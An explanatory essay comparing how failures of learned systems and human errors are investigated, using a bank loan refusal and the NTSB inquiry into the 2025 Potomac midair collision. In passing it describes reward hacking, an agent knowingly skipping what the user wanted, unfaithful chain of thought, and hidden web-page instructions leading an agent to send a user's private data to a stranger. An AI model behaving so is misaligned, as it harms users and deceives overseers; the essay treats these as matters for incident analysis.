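# Auditing and explaining the failures of black-box machine learning systems, compared with the analysis of human error

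## What does it mean to explain a failure, by a person or by a trained model?

A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. When one causes harm, people ask why, but the answer is often hard to get because many learned systems are black boxes. Anyone with access can see the inputs and outputs, but the workings in between do not yield a usable explanation. Investigators have long asked the same question about people. *Annex 13* (2016), the accident investigation rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, dates common standards for aircraft accident inquiries to 1951. Much of the vocabulary for explaining a machine's failure comes from such inquiries and from the courts.

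An applicant for a bank loan earns £45,000 a year, £30,000 in salary and £15,000 from freelance work. The bank counts freelance income, and its policy is to lend to people who earn £45,000 but not to people who earn £30,000, so refusing her would be a mistake. The application form has a single box for income, which a payroll check fills with £30,000. A tick elsewhere on the form shows that she has other work, and her tax return is attached. In one case, a loan officer reads the income box, skips the tax return and refuses her the loan. In the other, a credit model, trained to estimate the chance that a borrower will repay, receives the contents of the boxes and rejects the application.

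Investigators can ask of either refusal what happened, why it happened, whether it will happen again, and who is accountable for it. What happened is easier to establish for the model, because the bank can recover the exact inputs, the model version and the output, a 0.76 chance of repayment against a cut-off of 0.80. For the officer, the bank has the file, a log of what he clicked and his memory of the afternoon. Neither record explains the refusal by itself. The officer may well open the next attachment, while the model will give the same score to the same inputs in every branch that uses it. In both cases, an applicant who is refused a loan never has the chance to repay it, so no later event shows the bank that it was wrong.

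Answering one of the four questions does not necessarily answer the others. The bank could submit ten files like hers and learn that the failure will recur, but not why. Under ICAO's rules, an investigation aims only to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Courts can decide who pays without asking why the failure happened. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, give the example of strict liability in US product law, where a person injured by a poor design can recover damages regardless of how the manufacturer came to choose it.

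Post-incident analysis and audits both address these questions. Post-incident analysis starts from a particular failure, reconstructs what happened and why, and identifies what would prevent a repeat. An audit checks a system and its records against a stated standard, and the auditor must be able to report the findings. An auditor could discover, before any freelancer complains, that the bank refuses freelancers whom its policy favours.

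### A rule that nobody wrote

To build the credit model, engineers collect records of past loans, each with the contents of the boxes and a note of whether the borrower repaid. These are the training examples. The engineers then choose a formula with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters or weights. One of the simplest is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here p is the estimated chance of repayment, each x is the content of one box, each w is the weight on that box, and b is a constant. Last, they choose an objective, a single number that measures how badly the estimates fit the examples. A common objective is the average penalty across all borrowers, where the penalty is −ln p for a borrower who repaid and −ln(1 − p) for one who did not. For an estimate of 0.76, the penalty is 0.27 if the borrower repaid and 1.43 if not. Training is the search for parameters that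 make the average small. A program calculates which way to adjust each parameter, adjusts them all slightly, and repeats this many times.

Suppose training ends with a weight of 0.6 for every £10,000 of income, and everything else in the applicant's file adds up to −0.65. With £30,000 entered as her income, z is 1.15 and p is 0.76. With £45,000, z is 2.05 and p is 0.89, well over the cut-off. Nobody at the bank chose the weight of 0.6. The program contains lines that multiply, add and compare, and the same lines would have approved her if the parameter file had held different numbers. It has no line that turns away anyone below a certain income, as an engineer might find in a conventional program.

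A person can still read a formula with twenty weights, so a learned system need not be a black box. Large neural networks are harder to read because they pass their inputs through many layers of sums like this one, and income has no weight of its own that an engineer could look up. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), such models learn by adjusting billions of internal connections, and engineers design the rules of training but not the resulting behaviour.

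The objective is also a stand-in for what the bank wants. If the engineers had scored the model only on how few of its approved borrowers default, it could have gotten a perfect score by approving almost nobody. Getting a high training or test score in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

The bank might instead give the job to an agent, a language model that acts through tools over many steps. The agent might open the file, query a credit bureau, read the tax return and draft the letter. It leaves a transcript, a stored record of its instructions, actions, results and chain of thought (the reasoning text the model writes before it answers or acts). An investigator can search the transcript for the step that went wrong. Perhaps the tool that opens attachments timed out and the agent carried on with the salary alone. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal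 and Chan (2025) want investigators to have such activity logs, as well as system documentation and information about the tools. They point out that public incident databases usually lack the chain of thought, because reporting is voluntary and the material can be sensitive.

A transcript raises the question of whether the agent misread the file or knew that the bank would want the tax return read and skipped it anyway. This question hardly arises for a scoring formula. Model forensics investigates why a model took a harmful action, and whether the action was a mistake or knowingly against the user's intent. The transcript is evidence but does not settle the question, because the agent's weights are as hard to read as before and the reasoning text may leave out what drove the decision.

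### Several causes at once

Lawyers and engineers use much the same test to decide whether something caused a harm: would the harm have occurred if that thing had been different? In job discrimination cases, US federal judges explain this test to juries in the words of a Ninth Circuit model instruction, *10.3 Civil Rights—Title VII—Disparate Treatment—“Because of” Defined* (2022). It tells jurors to change one thing at a time and see whether the outcome changes. NASA's *Root Cause Analysis Overview* (2003) has investigators draw a tree of possible causes and keep only those whose correction would have prevented the outcome.

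Applied to the two refusals, the test gives results like these.

| One thing changed | Officer | Model |
|---|---|---|
| The income box reads £45,000 | Approves | Approves |
| A colleague rereads every refused file, attachments included | Bank reverses the refusal | Bank reverses the refusal |
| The officer opens the tax return | Approves | No effect |
| The training examples include many freelancers who earned more than the box showed, and repaid | No effect | Approves |
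| The cut-off is 0.75 and not 0.80 | No effect | Approves |
| The officer has twenty files that afternoon and not forty | Might approve | No effect |

Each refusal has several causes that all pass the but-for test, which is normal. The Ninth Circuit instruction describes a collision in which one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn, and calls each a but-for cause. Such a cause need not be the only one or even the main one. So investigators who name "the cause" have chosen one of several, usually for a reason unrelated to the test, such as who can afford to pay or what is cheapest to fix.

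Passing the test does not make something a fault either. With a lower cut-off, this applicant would have got her loan, but the bank would also have approved people it has good reason to refuse.

The test can miss causes as well. Suppose the income figure and her house move last month were each enough to make the model refuse her. Correcting the income alone would not change the refusal, and neither would removing only the move, so neither counts as a cause, even though together they account for the whole result. Testing changes in combination solves this problem, and an older definition in an ICAO working paper allows for it by counting events that did the damage "alone, or in combination with others".

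Knowing what would have happened is a separate problem. The bank can test some of the entries in the model's column by experiment. In a counterfactual re-run, it runs the system again with one thing changed, here £45,000 in the income box, and sees whether the failure still occurs. The row about training examples takes more work to check because the bank has to train a new model. The entries in the officer's column rest on judgement because he can't repeat the same afternoon with one thing changed.

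Investigators also sort causes by their distance from the harm. The proximate cause is the last event that led directly to it, such as the officer pressing "refuse" or the score coming out below the cut-off. A root cause is an earlier condition whose removal would have prevented the failure and others like it. NASA gives the example of a blown fuse that puts out the lights. Someone could replace the fuse, or go further back and repair the wire that shorted. But if the wiring was poor because the maintenance budget was too small, other systems will fail in the same way until someone corrects the budget.

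How far back an investigation should go is partly a convention. In its procedural requirements for mishaps, NASA (2017) accepts only organisational factors as root causes, such as staffing, policy and management decisions, and requires investigators to continue until they reach one or run out of data. Under the 2003 overview, they may also stop at a problem that neither the agency nor its contractors can correct. By either rule, an investigation that ends at "the officer was careless" or "the model gave her a low score" has stopped too early. In both versions of the loan story, the search might end at a form that the bank introduced without trying it on anyone with two incomes.

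Contributing factors are weaker than causes, although definitions differ. NASA defines a contributing factor as something whose removal would not by itself have prevented the outcome, while ICAO defines it as anything whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. The officer's forty files fit both definitions. The international federation of airline pilots' associations (IFALPA) would keep only this weaker term. Its *Removal of "Causes" in Final Reports* (2023) argues that the word "cause" oversimplifies what lies behind an accident. That is a fair complaint about reports that name a single cause, but without the word, a reader could no longer tell the missing income, which decided the matter, from the heavy workload, which only made the mistake more likely.

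Ezell and colleagues apply this layering to AI agents. They place cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request, closest to the harm. Further back, they place system factors, which include training data and the developer's standing instructions, and contextual factors, which include the task, the tools and the information the agent encounters. In one of their examples, an agent sends a user's private data to a stranger because a web page contained hidden instructions. The page is a contextual factor, and weak filtering of inputs is a system factor. The developer can improve the filter, and whoever deploys the agent can block the site.

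### Who wants the explanation

The applicant, the bank's engineers and a court need different explanations of the same decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, write that an explanation can help the affected person understand the decision, give her grounds to contest it, and tell her what to change to get a different result. They propose a short statement, for example that the bank refused the loan because her income was £30,000 and would have granted it at £45,000. Our applicant would see the mistake at once and could contest the decision that day without knowing anything about weights or training. Many such statements may be true of one decision, and Wachter and colleagues note that the smallest change is not always the most helpful one to report, since some facts about a person cannot change. US credit law already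 requires lenders to give people reasons for a refusal. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) describes how lenders generally find the principal reasons by comparing the applicant's figures with the population average.

That statement would be of little use to an engineer, who needs to know which part of the system to change. Feature attribution scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output, and here it would give the income box a high score. Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour, and might show how few freelancers the model had learned from.

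A court wants to know whether a factor played a part that the law forbids or requires. Doshi-Velez and colleagues hold that a useful explanation answers at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. If a neighbour with a single salary of £45,000 got the loan, the third question applies to our applicant. If she alleges that the bank refused her because she is a woman, the court needs to know whether the decision would have been different had she been a man. An accurate account of the income box may not be enough to answer that, because women applying to this bank might combine a salary with freelance work more often than men do. The form would then have disadvantaged women more than men without recording anyone's sex.

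Doshi-Velez and colleagues also observe that explanations take time and effort, and that society does not demand one for every decision. They say people generally owe an explanation when the decision affected somebody else, when knowing whether it was mistaken has some value, and when there is reason to suspect that it was. The refused loan meets all three conditions, whether an officer or a model refused it. Asking for more transparency from the model than from the officer would be a double standard, though it might be a justified one.

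An explanation should be faithful no matter who receives it, which means it should name the factors that actually produced the decision. The officer might tell the applicant that he refused her because freelance income is too unstable to count. That reason sounds plausible, but if he never opened the attachment, it isn't why he refused her. An agent's chain of thought can be unfaithful in the same way.

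### What counts as an AI incident

An inquiry starts only after somebody decides that an event calls for one, and official definitions disagree about which events do. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the definition of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. Financial harm counts as harm to property, so the model's refusal could qualify. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm but did not is an AI hazard, a category that includes near misses.

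Suppose a supervisor opens the tax return and reverses the model's refusal an hour before the letter goes out. The OECD would class this as a hazard, not an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions and finds that they differ on whether near misses count as incidents. The EU's AI Act, which requires reporting of "serious incidents", also excludes near misses, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes "near harm" events. California's law on the most advanced models mostly requires actual harm, but makes an exception for a model that deceives its own developer, outside a test, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. New York has adopted the same definition.

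Older safety fields have less trouble here. NASA uses "incident" for both mishaps and close calls, and ICAO notes that an accident and a serious incident differ "only in the result". The supervisor's lucky timing did not change the form, the training examples or the cut-off, so an investigator could learn as much from the near miss as from the letter. Sidhu and colleagues report that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses.

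The definitions also do not settle whether the bank has had one incident or four hundred if the model refused four hundred freelancers before anyone noticed, a question that one officer's mistake seldom raises.

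## How are human errors investigated, and how reliable are the findings?

Aviation has some of the most detailed procedures for investigating human error. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year. According to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*, in each investigation the agency gathers facts, determines the probable cause and then makes safety recommendations, usually within 12 to 24 months.

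One recent inquiry examined a collision over Washington on the evening of 29 January 2025. An army helicopter was flying south along the Potomac River on Route 4, a published helicopter route. A regional jet was approaching Reagan National Airport from the south, and the tower controller had asked its crew to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1, which took the jet across Route 4. When the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet, the instructor pilot replied that he had it in sight and would keep clear of it by eye. Two minutes later the aircraft collided, killing all 67 people aboard.

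### From the wreckage to a probable cause

NTSB staff lead working groups of experts in different specialities from the "parties", such as the airline, the unions, the manufacturers and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and runs air traffic control. A major inquiry can involve more than 100 specialists, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual*. The parties know the equipment, but they may also be at fault. *Safety in the Skies*, a review of the NTSB by the research institute RAND, warned that these conflicts of interest could jeopardise an investigation's integrity.

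Recorders establish the sequence of events. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) is the Board chairwoman's presentation of the full analysis to Congress, and it relies heavily on the helicopter's cockpit voice recorder. The controller had said that the jet was "circling" to runway 33, but the crew did not hear that word because radio reception was poor. Seconds before the collision he told them to "pass behind" the jet, but a microphone key pressed in the helicopter for 0.8 seconds blocked those words. A recording made in the tower would have shown only that he had given both messages.

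Investigators examined the wreckage and found no failure of structure, engines or controls. They could not measure the error in the helicopter's own altimeters, so they tested three other helicopters from the same battalion and found a discrepancy of about 100 feet in each. The crew probably believed they were below the route's 200-foot ceiling when they were above it.

Investigators check interviews against the recordings because people's accounts of their own conduct are often unreliable. The controller recalled feeling "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision, which matches a peak of ten aircraft on his frequency. His supervisor said that helicopters did not need their own controller because there had been only one helicopter at a time, but there were five at that peak. Nobody could establish why one controller was covering both jobs that day, because the tower had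 stopped requiring supervisors to log the reason. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) also records that the controllers gave samples for drug tests the next afternoon but never took the alcohol tests that federal rules required.

To judge the helicopter pilot's workload, investigators asked another army pilot to fly the same path in a simulator set to that night's conditions. A video of his eye showed him glancing down at his instruments 19 times in just under three minutes, and he reported having too little spare capacity for "easy attention" to anything else. Inquiries into human error rarely get closer to a counterfactual re-run than this, but it was only a rough approximation because it used a single pilot, who was not the original pilot and knew what he was re-enacting.

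The Board found that the instructor pilot, who had died, had probably picked out the wrong aircraft. No test could confirm this, but the evidence fits it. He answered almost at once, although the lights of several airplanes were clustered on the horizon. He never pointed out the jet to the other pilot, although he had pointed out earlier traffic. Just before the collision he asked her to come left, which would have made sense if the jet had been heading for runway 1. Only 5 to 7 percent of northbound arrivals had used runway 33 in the previous year.

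In January 2026 the Board members voted for 74 findings and 50 recommendations. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA first in its probable cause, for placing a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path and not acting on warnings about it. Next is the air traffic system's overreliance on pilots to avoid each other by sight. The report then lists the helicopter crew, the tower team and the Army as "also causal", followed by five contributing factors.

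The Board can urge but not require others to adopt its recommendations. In 2016 it asked the FAA to train controllers using two midair collisions from 2015 as case studies. The FAA left those cases out of its training, and in 2023 the Board closed the matter as "unacceptable action".

### Why safety inquiries are kept apart from blame

A witness who expects a lawsuit or a dismissal has good reason to say little. For this reason, *Title 49* of the U.S. Code bars both sides in a lawsuit for damages over an accident from using any part of the Board's report about it. A court may admit cockpit recordings that the Board has not published, but only under seal.

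Injured people can still sue, and their lawyers can collect the facts independently, but it is less clear how much of the Board's work they can use in court. The law firm Cranfill Sumner's guide, *What Information From an NTSB Report Is Admissible Evidence in Court*, says that courts admit at most the factual portions and never the probable cause. Some judges are stricter. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case in Washington state in which the court threw out both a Board report and the parts of an expert's declaration that drew on it.

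These rules don't protect witnesses from their employers. Homendy reports that some FAA staff feared retaliation during the Washington inquiry, and that one safety specialist would not speak to investigators until her retirement was final.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System goes further by protecting people who report their own mistakes. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew had an incident that the company discussed only internally. That December, TWA Flight 514 crashed in similar circumstances. The FAA and NASA set up the reporting system in 1976 so that such warnings would reach other airlines. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, NASA receives the reports because the FAA recognised that its enforcement role would discourage people from using the system.

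NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out the conditions for this protection. The FAA will not fine a pilot or suspend a licence if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years, and the pilot filed the report within ten days. NASA's analysts may telephone the reporter with questions, but they then remove all identifying details and destroy the original report. By the end of 2023 they had received 2,068,784 reports and sent out 7,436 safety alerts. The system's director told NBAA (2012), an association for business aviation, that the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation during critical phases of flight, resulted from these reports.

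Because reporting is voluntary, the totals cannot show how common a problem is. Reports also don't help if nobody acts on them. According to the NTSB, helicopters and airliners near Reagan National came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. Controllers had proposed moving Route 4 after a near miss in 2013, but the FAA had not moved it. The helicopter crew's brigade had never reported a near midair collision in the area.

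### What each model of error looks for

Investigators must decide what kinds of things can be causes before they know where to look. The best-known answer is the Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason developed in work that began with *Human Error* (1990). He pictured an organisation's defences as slices of cheese, each with holes. Some holes are active failures, such as a pilot's slip, and others are latent conditions, such as a bad procedure, which may go unnoticed for years. An accident happens when the holes line up. An investigator using this model looks for the defences that should have stopped the error and asks why each one failed.

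The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed for US military aviation, turns Reason's model into a coding scheme. It has four levels: unsafe acts, preconditions for those acts, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences. Investigators assign each factor to a category within a level, which lets them count patterns across hundreds of accidents.

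Hospitals mostly use root cause analysis. After a serious event, such as an operation on the wrong side of the body, a team of staff reconstructs the timeline, asks repeatedly why each step happened, and writes an action plan.

In STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a model developed by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), accidents happen when a system does not enforce the limits that keep it safe, even if every component works as designed. Her investigation method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), covers everyone with control over safety, from the operator to the regulator. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the investigator records each person's or organisation's safety responsibilities, their unsafe control actions, the context that explains those actions, and the flaws in their understanding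 of the situation.

The crash of Comair Flight 5191 at Lexington, Kentucky, shows how much the choice matters. Before dawn on 27 August 2006, the crew had clearance to take off from runway 22 but lined up on runway 26, which was half as long. The jet ran off the end, killing 49 of the 50 people aboard. The pilots had been talking about things unrelated to the flight while they taxied. Construction had recently changed the route to runway 22, and their chart did not show the change. The only controller in the tower had turned to paperwork after clearing them for takeoff. Simplified readings of the crash under HFACS and CAST follow.

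| | HFACS | CAST |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The unsafe act nearest the crash | The limit that the system failed to enforce: aircraft take off only from the assigned runway |
| Crew | Mistook the runway, and broke the sterile cockpit rule | Believed they were on runway 22, and no one corrected them |
| Controller | Looked away at the wrong moment | Was the last check on the crew's position, with no backup |
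| Outdated chart | A precondition for the crew's error | A failure to tell crews about a change at the airport |
| Likely remedy | Better cockpit discipline and supervision | A better way for airports, chart makers and the regulator to pass on changes |

Both readings use the same facts, and neither is wrong. HFACS focuses on the crew's conduct, and its original four levels have no obvious place for a chart maker or a regulator. CAST includes them but gives the investigator no rule for deciding which of many weak controls mattered most. Published analyses of the crash divide similarly. Bennett described latent errors combining to produce active ones, while Nelson, a Comair pilot who applied STAMP, asked why the existing controls had neither prevented nor detected the change for the worse. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to use the available cues to check their location.

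### Whether investigators agree

If a method finds real causes, two competent people who use it on the same case should get similar answers. Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer (2001) tested something close to this in *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors*. They had 14 experienced physicians review the records of 111 patients who had died in US veterans' hospitals and apply the but-for test by judging whether better care would have prevented each death. Agreement was poor. When one reviewer rated a death as probably or definitely preventable, there was a 16 percent chance that the next reviewer would agree and an 18 percent chance that the next would call it definitely not preventable.

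HFACS has done better in some trials. Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) trained 125 safety professionals for two days and had them sort 95 causal factors from real industrial accidents into the scheme's 19 categories. The participants agreed well with one another, and with their own answers two weeks later. However, the research team included both of the scheme's creators, and it gave participants causal factors that had already been identified, so the trial didn't test whether people would find the same causes in the evidence themselves. Nikki Olsen and Steven Shorrock (2010) gave air traffic staff whole incident reports to code with an Australian military version of HFACS, and found low agreement even on the broad categories.

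### The effect of knowing how it ended

Investigators know the outcome before they start, and this can make it seem more likely than it would have seemed beforehand. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Readers who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average. Those told that the British had won gave it 57 percent, although he asked them to judge from the same account. In a further experiment, he asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result, and the bias remained.

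Hindsight bias has held up in later research. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) pooled 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, which is modest but consistent. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) repeated one of Fischhoff's 1975 experiments with 890 people and found the bias again.

Outcomes also change how experts judge conduct. Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to review cases in which a patient was harmed. They wrote two versions of each case, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one reduced the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points.

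Investigators can limit this bias by looking at cases that ended well. Homendy reports that 260 of 523 helicopter flights had exceeded the altitude limit at some point on the stretch of Route 4 where the Washington collision happened. Flying too high was therefore common, though it looks like a blunder in an account of the crash alone. The controller's response can also be compared with that of other controllers. He questioned the helicopter crew within seconds of an automatic conflict alert, about 20 seconds before the collision, and the Board found that a proper safety alert at that point could have prevented it. In an earlier experiment that the Board cites, expert tower controllers took between 14 and 204 seconds on average to detect various abnormal events. These times do not excuse the missing safety alert, but they suggest that a safety system should not depend on a controller issuing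 one.

### Whether the recommendations work

An inquiry could get the causes partly wrong and still prevent the next accident, so whether similar accidents recur is a separate test. The results for hospital root cause analysis are discouraging. Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017) examined 302 analyses from eight years at one US academic medical centre. Several types of event kept recurring despite repeated analysis, and the most common proposed solution was training. Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues (2018) graded 1,137 recommendations from 227 analyses in the Australian state of Victoria and rated only 8 percent strong. Strong recommendations change equipment or the work itself, so that safety depends less on people remembering what to do.

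In a review of research up to 2018, Martin-Delgado and colleagues (2020) found 21 studies of root cause analysis, only two of which showed to some extent that the analyses had made patients safer. This is weak evidence of benefit, but it doesn't prove that the analyses fail, because serious events are rare at any one hospital and few studies have a comparison group. Hospitals may also have found the right cause and then chosen a weak remedy.

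Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel see a problem earlier in the process, in the manuals that investigators follow. For *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009), they read eight Swedish investigation manuals and traced how each one's assumptions about accidents shaped the work. Investigators collect the kinds of factors the manual lists, analyse them, and propose remedies based on that analysis, so they may never record a factor outside the manual's accident model. In a second study, the three researchers interviewed 22 investigators and found that many stopped at causes for which a practical remedy already existed. Investigators can also leave out possible remedies. *Evaluation of the ESReDA Cube Model*, a thesis on three crashes in which the aircraft stalled, found that new ideas for preventing stalls existed but that the investigators had not recommended them.

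Even if all of this is true, the inquiries can still be useful, because a recommendation can work when the account of the causes is incomplete. On 11 March 2025, six weeks after the Washington collision, the NTSB urged the FAA to close the relevant stretch of Route 4 whenever aircraft were landing on runway 33. The Board would not settle on a probable cause for another ten months, and it had not yet decided what the instructor pilot had seen or how the tower had performed. Closing the route would keep helicopters out of the jets' path whatever the answers were.

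That defence works for measures that remove a hazard outright, but much less well for retraining, which helps only if investigators were right about what people misunderstood. The Board's later recommendation to train controllers in managing threats and errors depends on its account of what went wrong in the tower, and the evidence for that account includes the memories of people who had just witnessed a disaster.

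## Do people ask for more explanation from machines than from humans?

People ask for more explanation from machines than from humans, but the difference is modest, and they ask a good deal of humans too. The most direct evidence comes from *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022), which reports three online experiments with about 200 people each. Each participant read about one decision, made by either a person or an algorithm. In one experiment, a judge or an algorithm rated a car thief as likely to reoffend, and the thief got five years in prison. The other two involved screening recorded job interviews and diagnosing illness from medical scans. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far the decision-maker should have to explain what information it considered and how it weighed that information.

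The *Supplemental Materials for The Human Black-Box* report that participants demanded more explanation from the algorithm than from the human in all three cases. The gap, measured as Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual answers), was 0.59 for sentencing, 0.73 for recruiting and 0.36 for diagnosis. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Average demand was above the midpoint of the scale even for the human deciders. Each participant judged only one decider, so nobody knowingly applied a double standard.

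### The illusion of understanding people

Judges, recruiters and doctors often don't explain how they reach their decisions. Bonezzi and colleagues suspected that people accept this because they think they already know how these professionals decide. They used a standard psychological test in which people rate their understanding of how something works before and after trying to explain it. People tend to overrate their understanding until they have to explain it, so a sharp fall in the rating suggests that the understanding was an illusion.

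They ran the test on the same three kinds of decision, with about 400 people in each experiment. Half the participants rated their understanding straight away. The other half first wrote out in detail how the judge, recruiter, radiologist or algorithm reaches a decision, putting "GAP" wherever they got stuck, before giving a rating. The table shows the average ratings from these experiments beside the earlier ratings of demand for explanation, all on scales from 1 to 7.

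| Decision | Demand for explanation (human / algorithm) | Felt understanding, rated straight away (human / algorithm) | Felt understanding, rated after trying to explain (human / algorithm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending | 5.17 / 5.79 | 5.35 / 3.96 | 3.22 / 3.03 |
| Job interview on video | 4.73 / 5.66 | 5.92 / 4.15 | 3.74 / 2.94 |
| Medical scan | 5.43 / 5.77 | 4.69 / 3.17 | 2.94 / 2.61 |

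People who had tried to explain the judge's decisions rated their understanding 2.1 points lower than people who had not. The difference was only 0.9 points for the algorithm, so people overestimated their understanding of it too, but by less. Trying to explain did not always close the gap between humans and algorithms. Participants still felt they understood recruiters better than hiring algorithms, perhaps because many had been through job interviews.

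Bonezzi and colleagues think the illusion arises partly because people project their own reasoning onto other people. In a further experiment with 400 participants, they told some that ordinary people are good at judging whether a defendant will reoffend, and others that ordinary people are very bad at it. After trying to explain a judge's reasoning, the first group lowered their ratings by 1.38 points and the second by only 0.48. The same information made no reliable difference to the illusion about algorithms. In another experiment, asking people to write about how they differed from a radiologist reduced the illusion about radiologists, but asking them to write about how they differed from an algorithm did not reduce the illusion about algorithms. Some of the illusion remained, so projection probably doesn't fully explain it.

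Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge found the illusion in medicine too. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* reports five experiments with 2,699 people. The researchers preregistered all five, recording their plans before collecting data. Participants overestimated how well they understood doctors' decisions, and so believed that they understood doctors better than algorithms.

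It is less certain that the illusion causes the extra demand for explanation. Bonezzi and colleagues measured the two in separate experiments, so they could not check whether the people with the strongest illusion asked for the least explanation from humans. *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms* (Young, 2022) offers another reason for the extra demand. Becoming a judge takes many years and is highly competitive, so people may take a judge's career as evidence of sound decisions. A good track record might reassure them about an algorithm in the same way. The experiments on demand cannot rule this out, because participants knew nothing about how accurate the human or the algorithm was.

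Giving people the explanations they ask for may also fail to improve their understanding. *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* (Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak, 2024) found that believing an explanation is available can make people feel that they understand an algorithm, even if they never read the explanation. A bank could reassure applicants by adding a "how we decide" link to its refusal letters, without any of them learning about the income box.

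### When an explanation costs accuracy

Some of the most accurate models are also the hardest to explain, so people may have to choose between accuracy and explanation. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies of that choice, with 2,475 people. The studies covered only AI, so they show how much people value explanations from machines but not whether they hold humans to a different standard.

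People wanted explanations when they did not have to trade accuracy for them. Representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons rated the importance of explainability at about 3.7 out of 5 on average across a range of uses. In an earlier sample of 170, the median rating was 5 for an AI that reviews parole cases and 2 for one that organises photographs. In an experiment that varied the details of each case, explanations mattered more to the 84 participants when the stakes were high (d = 0.33) and when the AI was allocating something scarce (d = 0.19).

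The researchers then asked participants to trade accuracy against explainability by moving a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was the reverse. A group of 112 people and a representative sample of 1,344 Americans both mildly preferred accuracy, with averages about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint. The preference was stronger when stakes were high or resources were scarce, although in the larger sample those effects were tiny (d = 0.06 and 0.03).

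So people were most willing to give up explanations in the cases where they valued them most. These preferences are compatible, since someone with a serious illness has more reason to want both a correct diagnosis and an explanation of how the doctor or machine reached it. The slider may have exaggerated the preference for accuracy, because an AI that is "not at all accurate" is useless however well it is explained. Nussberger and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition of accuracy, which mentioned mistakes, may have made accuracy more attractive.

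People who had longer to think gave answers that varied more by scenario. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members who met for five days and voted on three AI systems that differed in accuracy and explainability. The jurors preferred accuracy in healthcare. In the other scenarios, they valued explainability as much as accuracy or more. Thirty-six people are too few to represent a country, but their votes are a reason not to assume the medical result applies to loans or jobs.

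### Losing trust after a mistake

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested how seeing a system make errors affects people's trust in it. They ran five studies with 2,367 people in total. Participants had to bet on either a statistical model or a human forecaster, usually themselves, and could earn money for accurate forecasts. Before choosing, some saw the model's forecasts and the right answers, some saw only the human's results, some saw both and some saw neither.

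In the largest study, 1,036 people guessed where a US state ranked for departing airline passengers. The model's average error was about half theirs. According to the counts in *Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of the study's data, 57 percent of those who had not seen the model's forecasts bet on it, compared with 43 percent of those who had. Across the five studies, people who saw both the model's and the human's forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83 percent of them saw it do better than the human.

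In the four studies that tested both effects, seeing the model's errors reduced confidence in the model every time, while seeing the human's errors significantly reduced confidence in the human only once. The phrase "algorithm aversion" can mislead, because in the largest study most people who had not seen the model at work preferred it to their own judgement.

In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people avoid algorithmic advice partly because they assume that algorithms, unlike humans, cannot learn from mistakes. They say this assumption is often wrong, and suggest telling people about an algorithm's ability to learn. But the assumption is correct for a model like the bank's, which does not change until someone retrains it.

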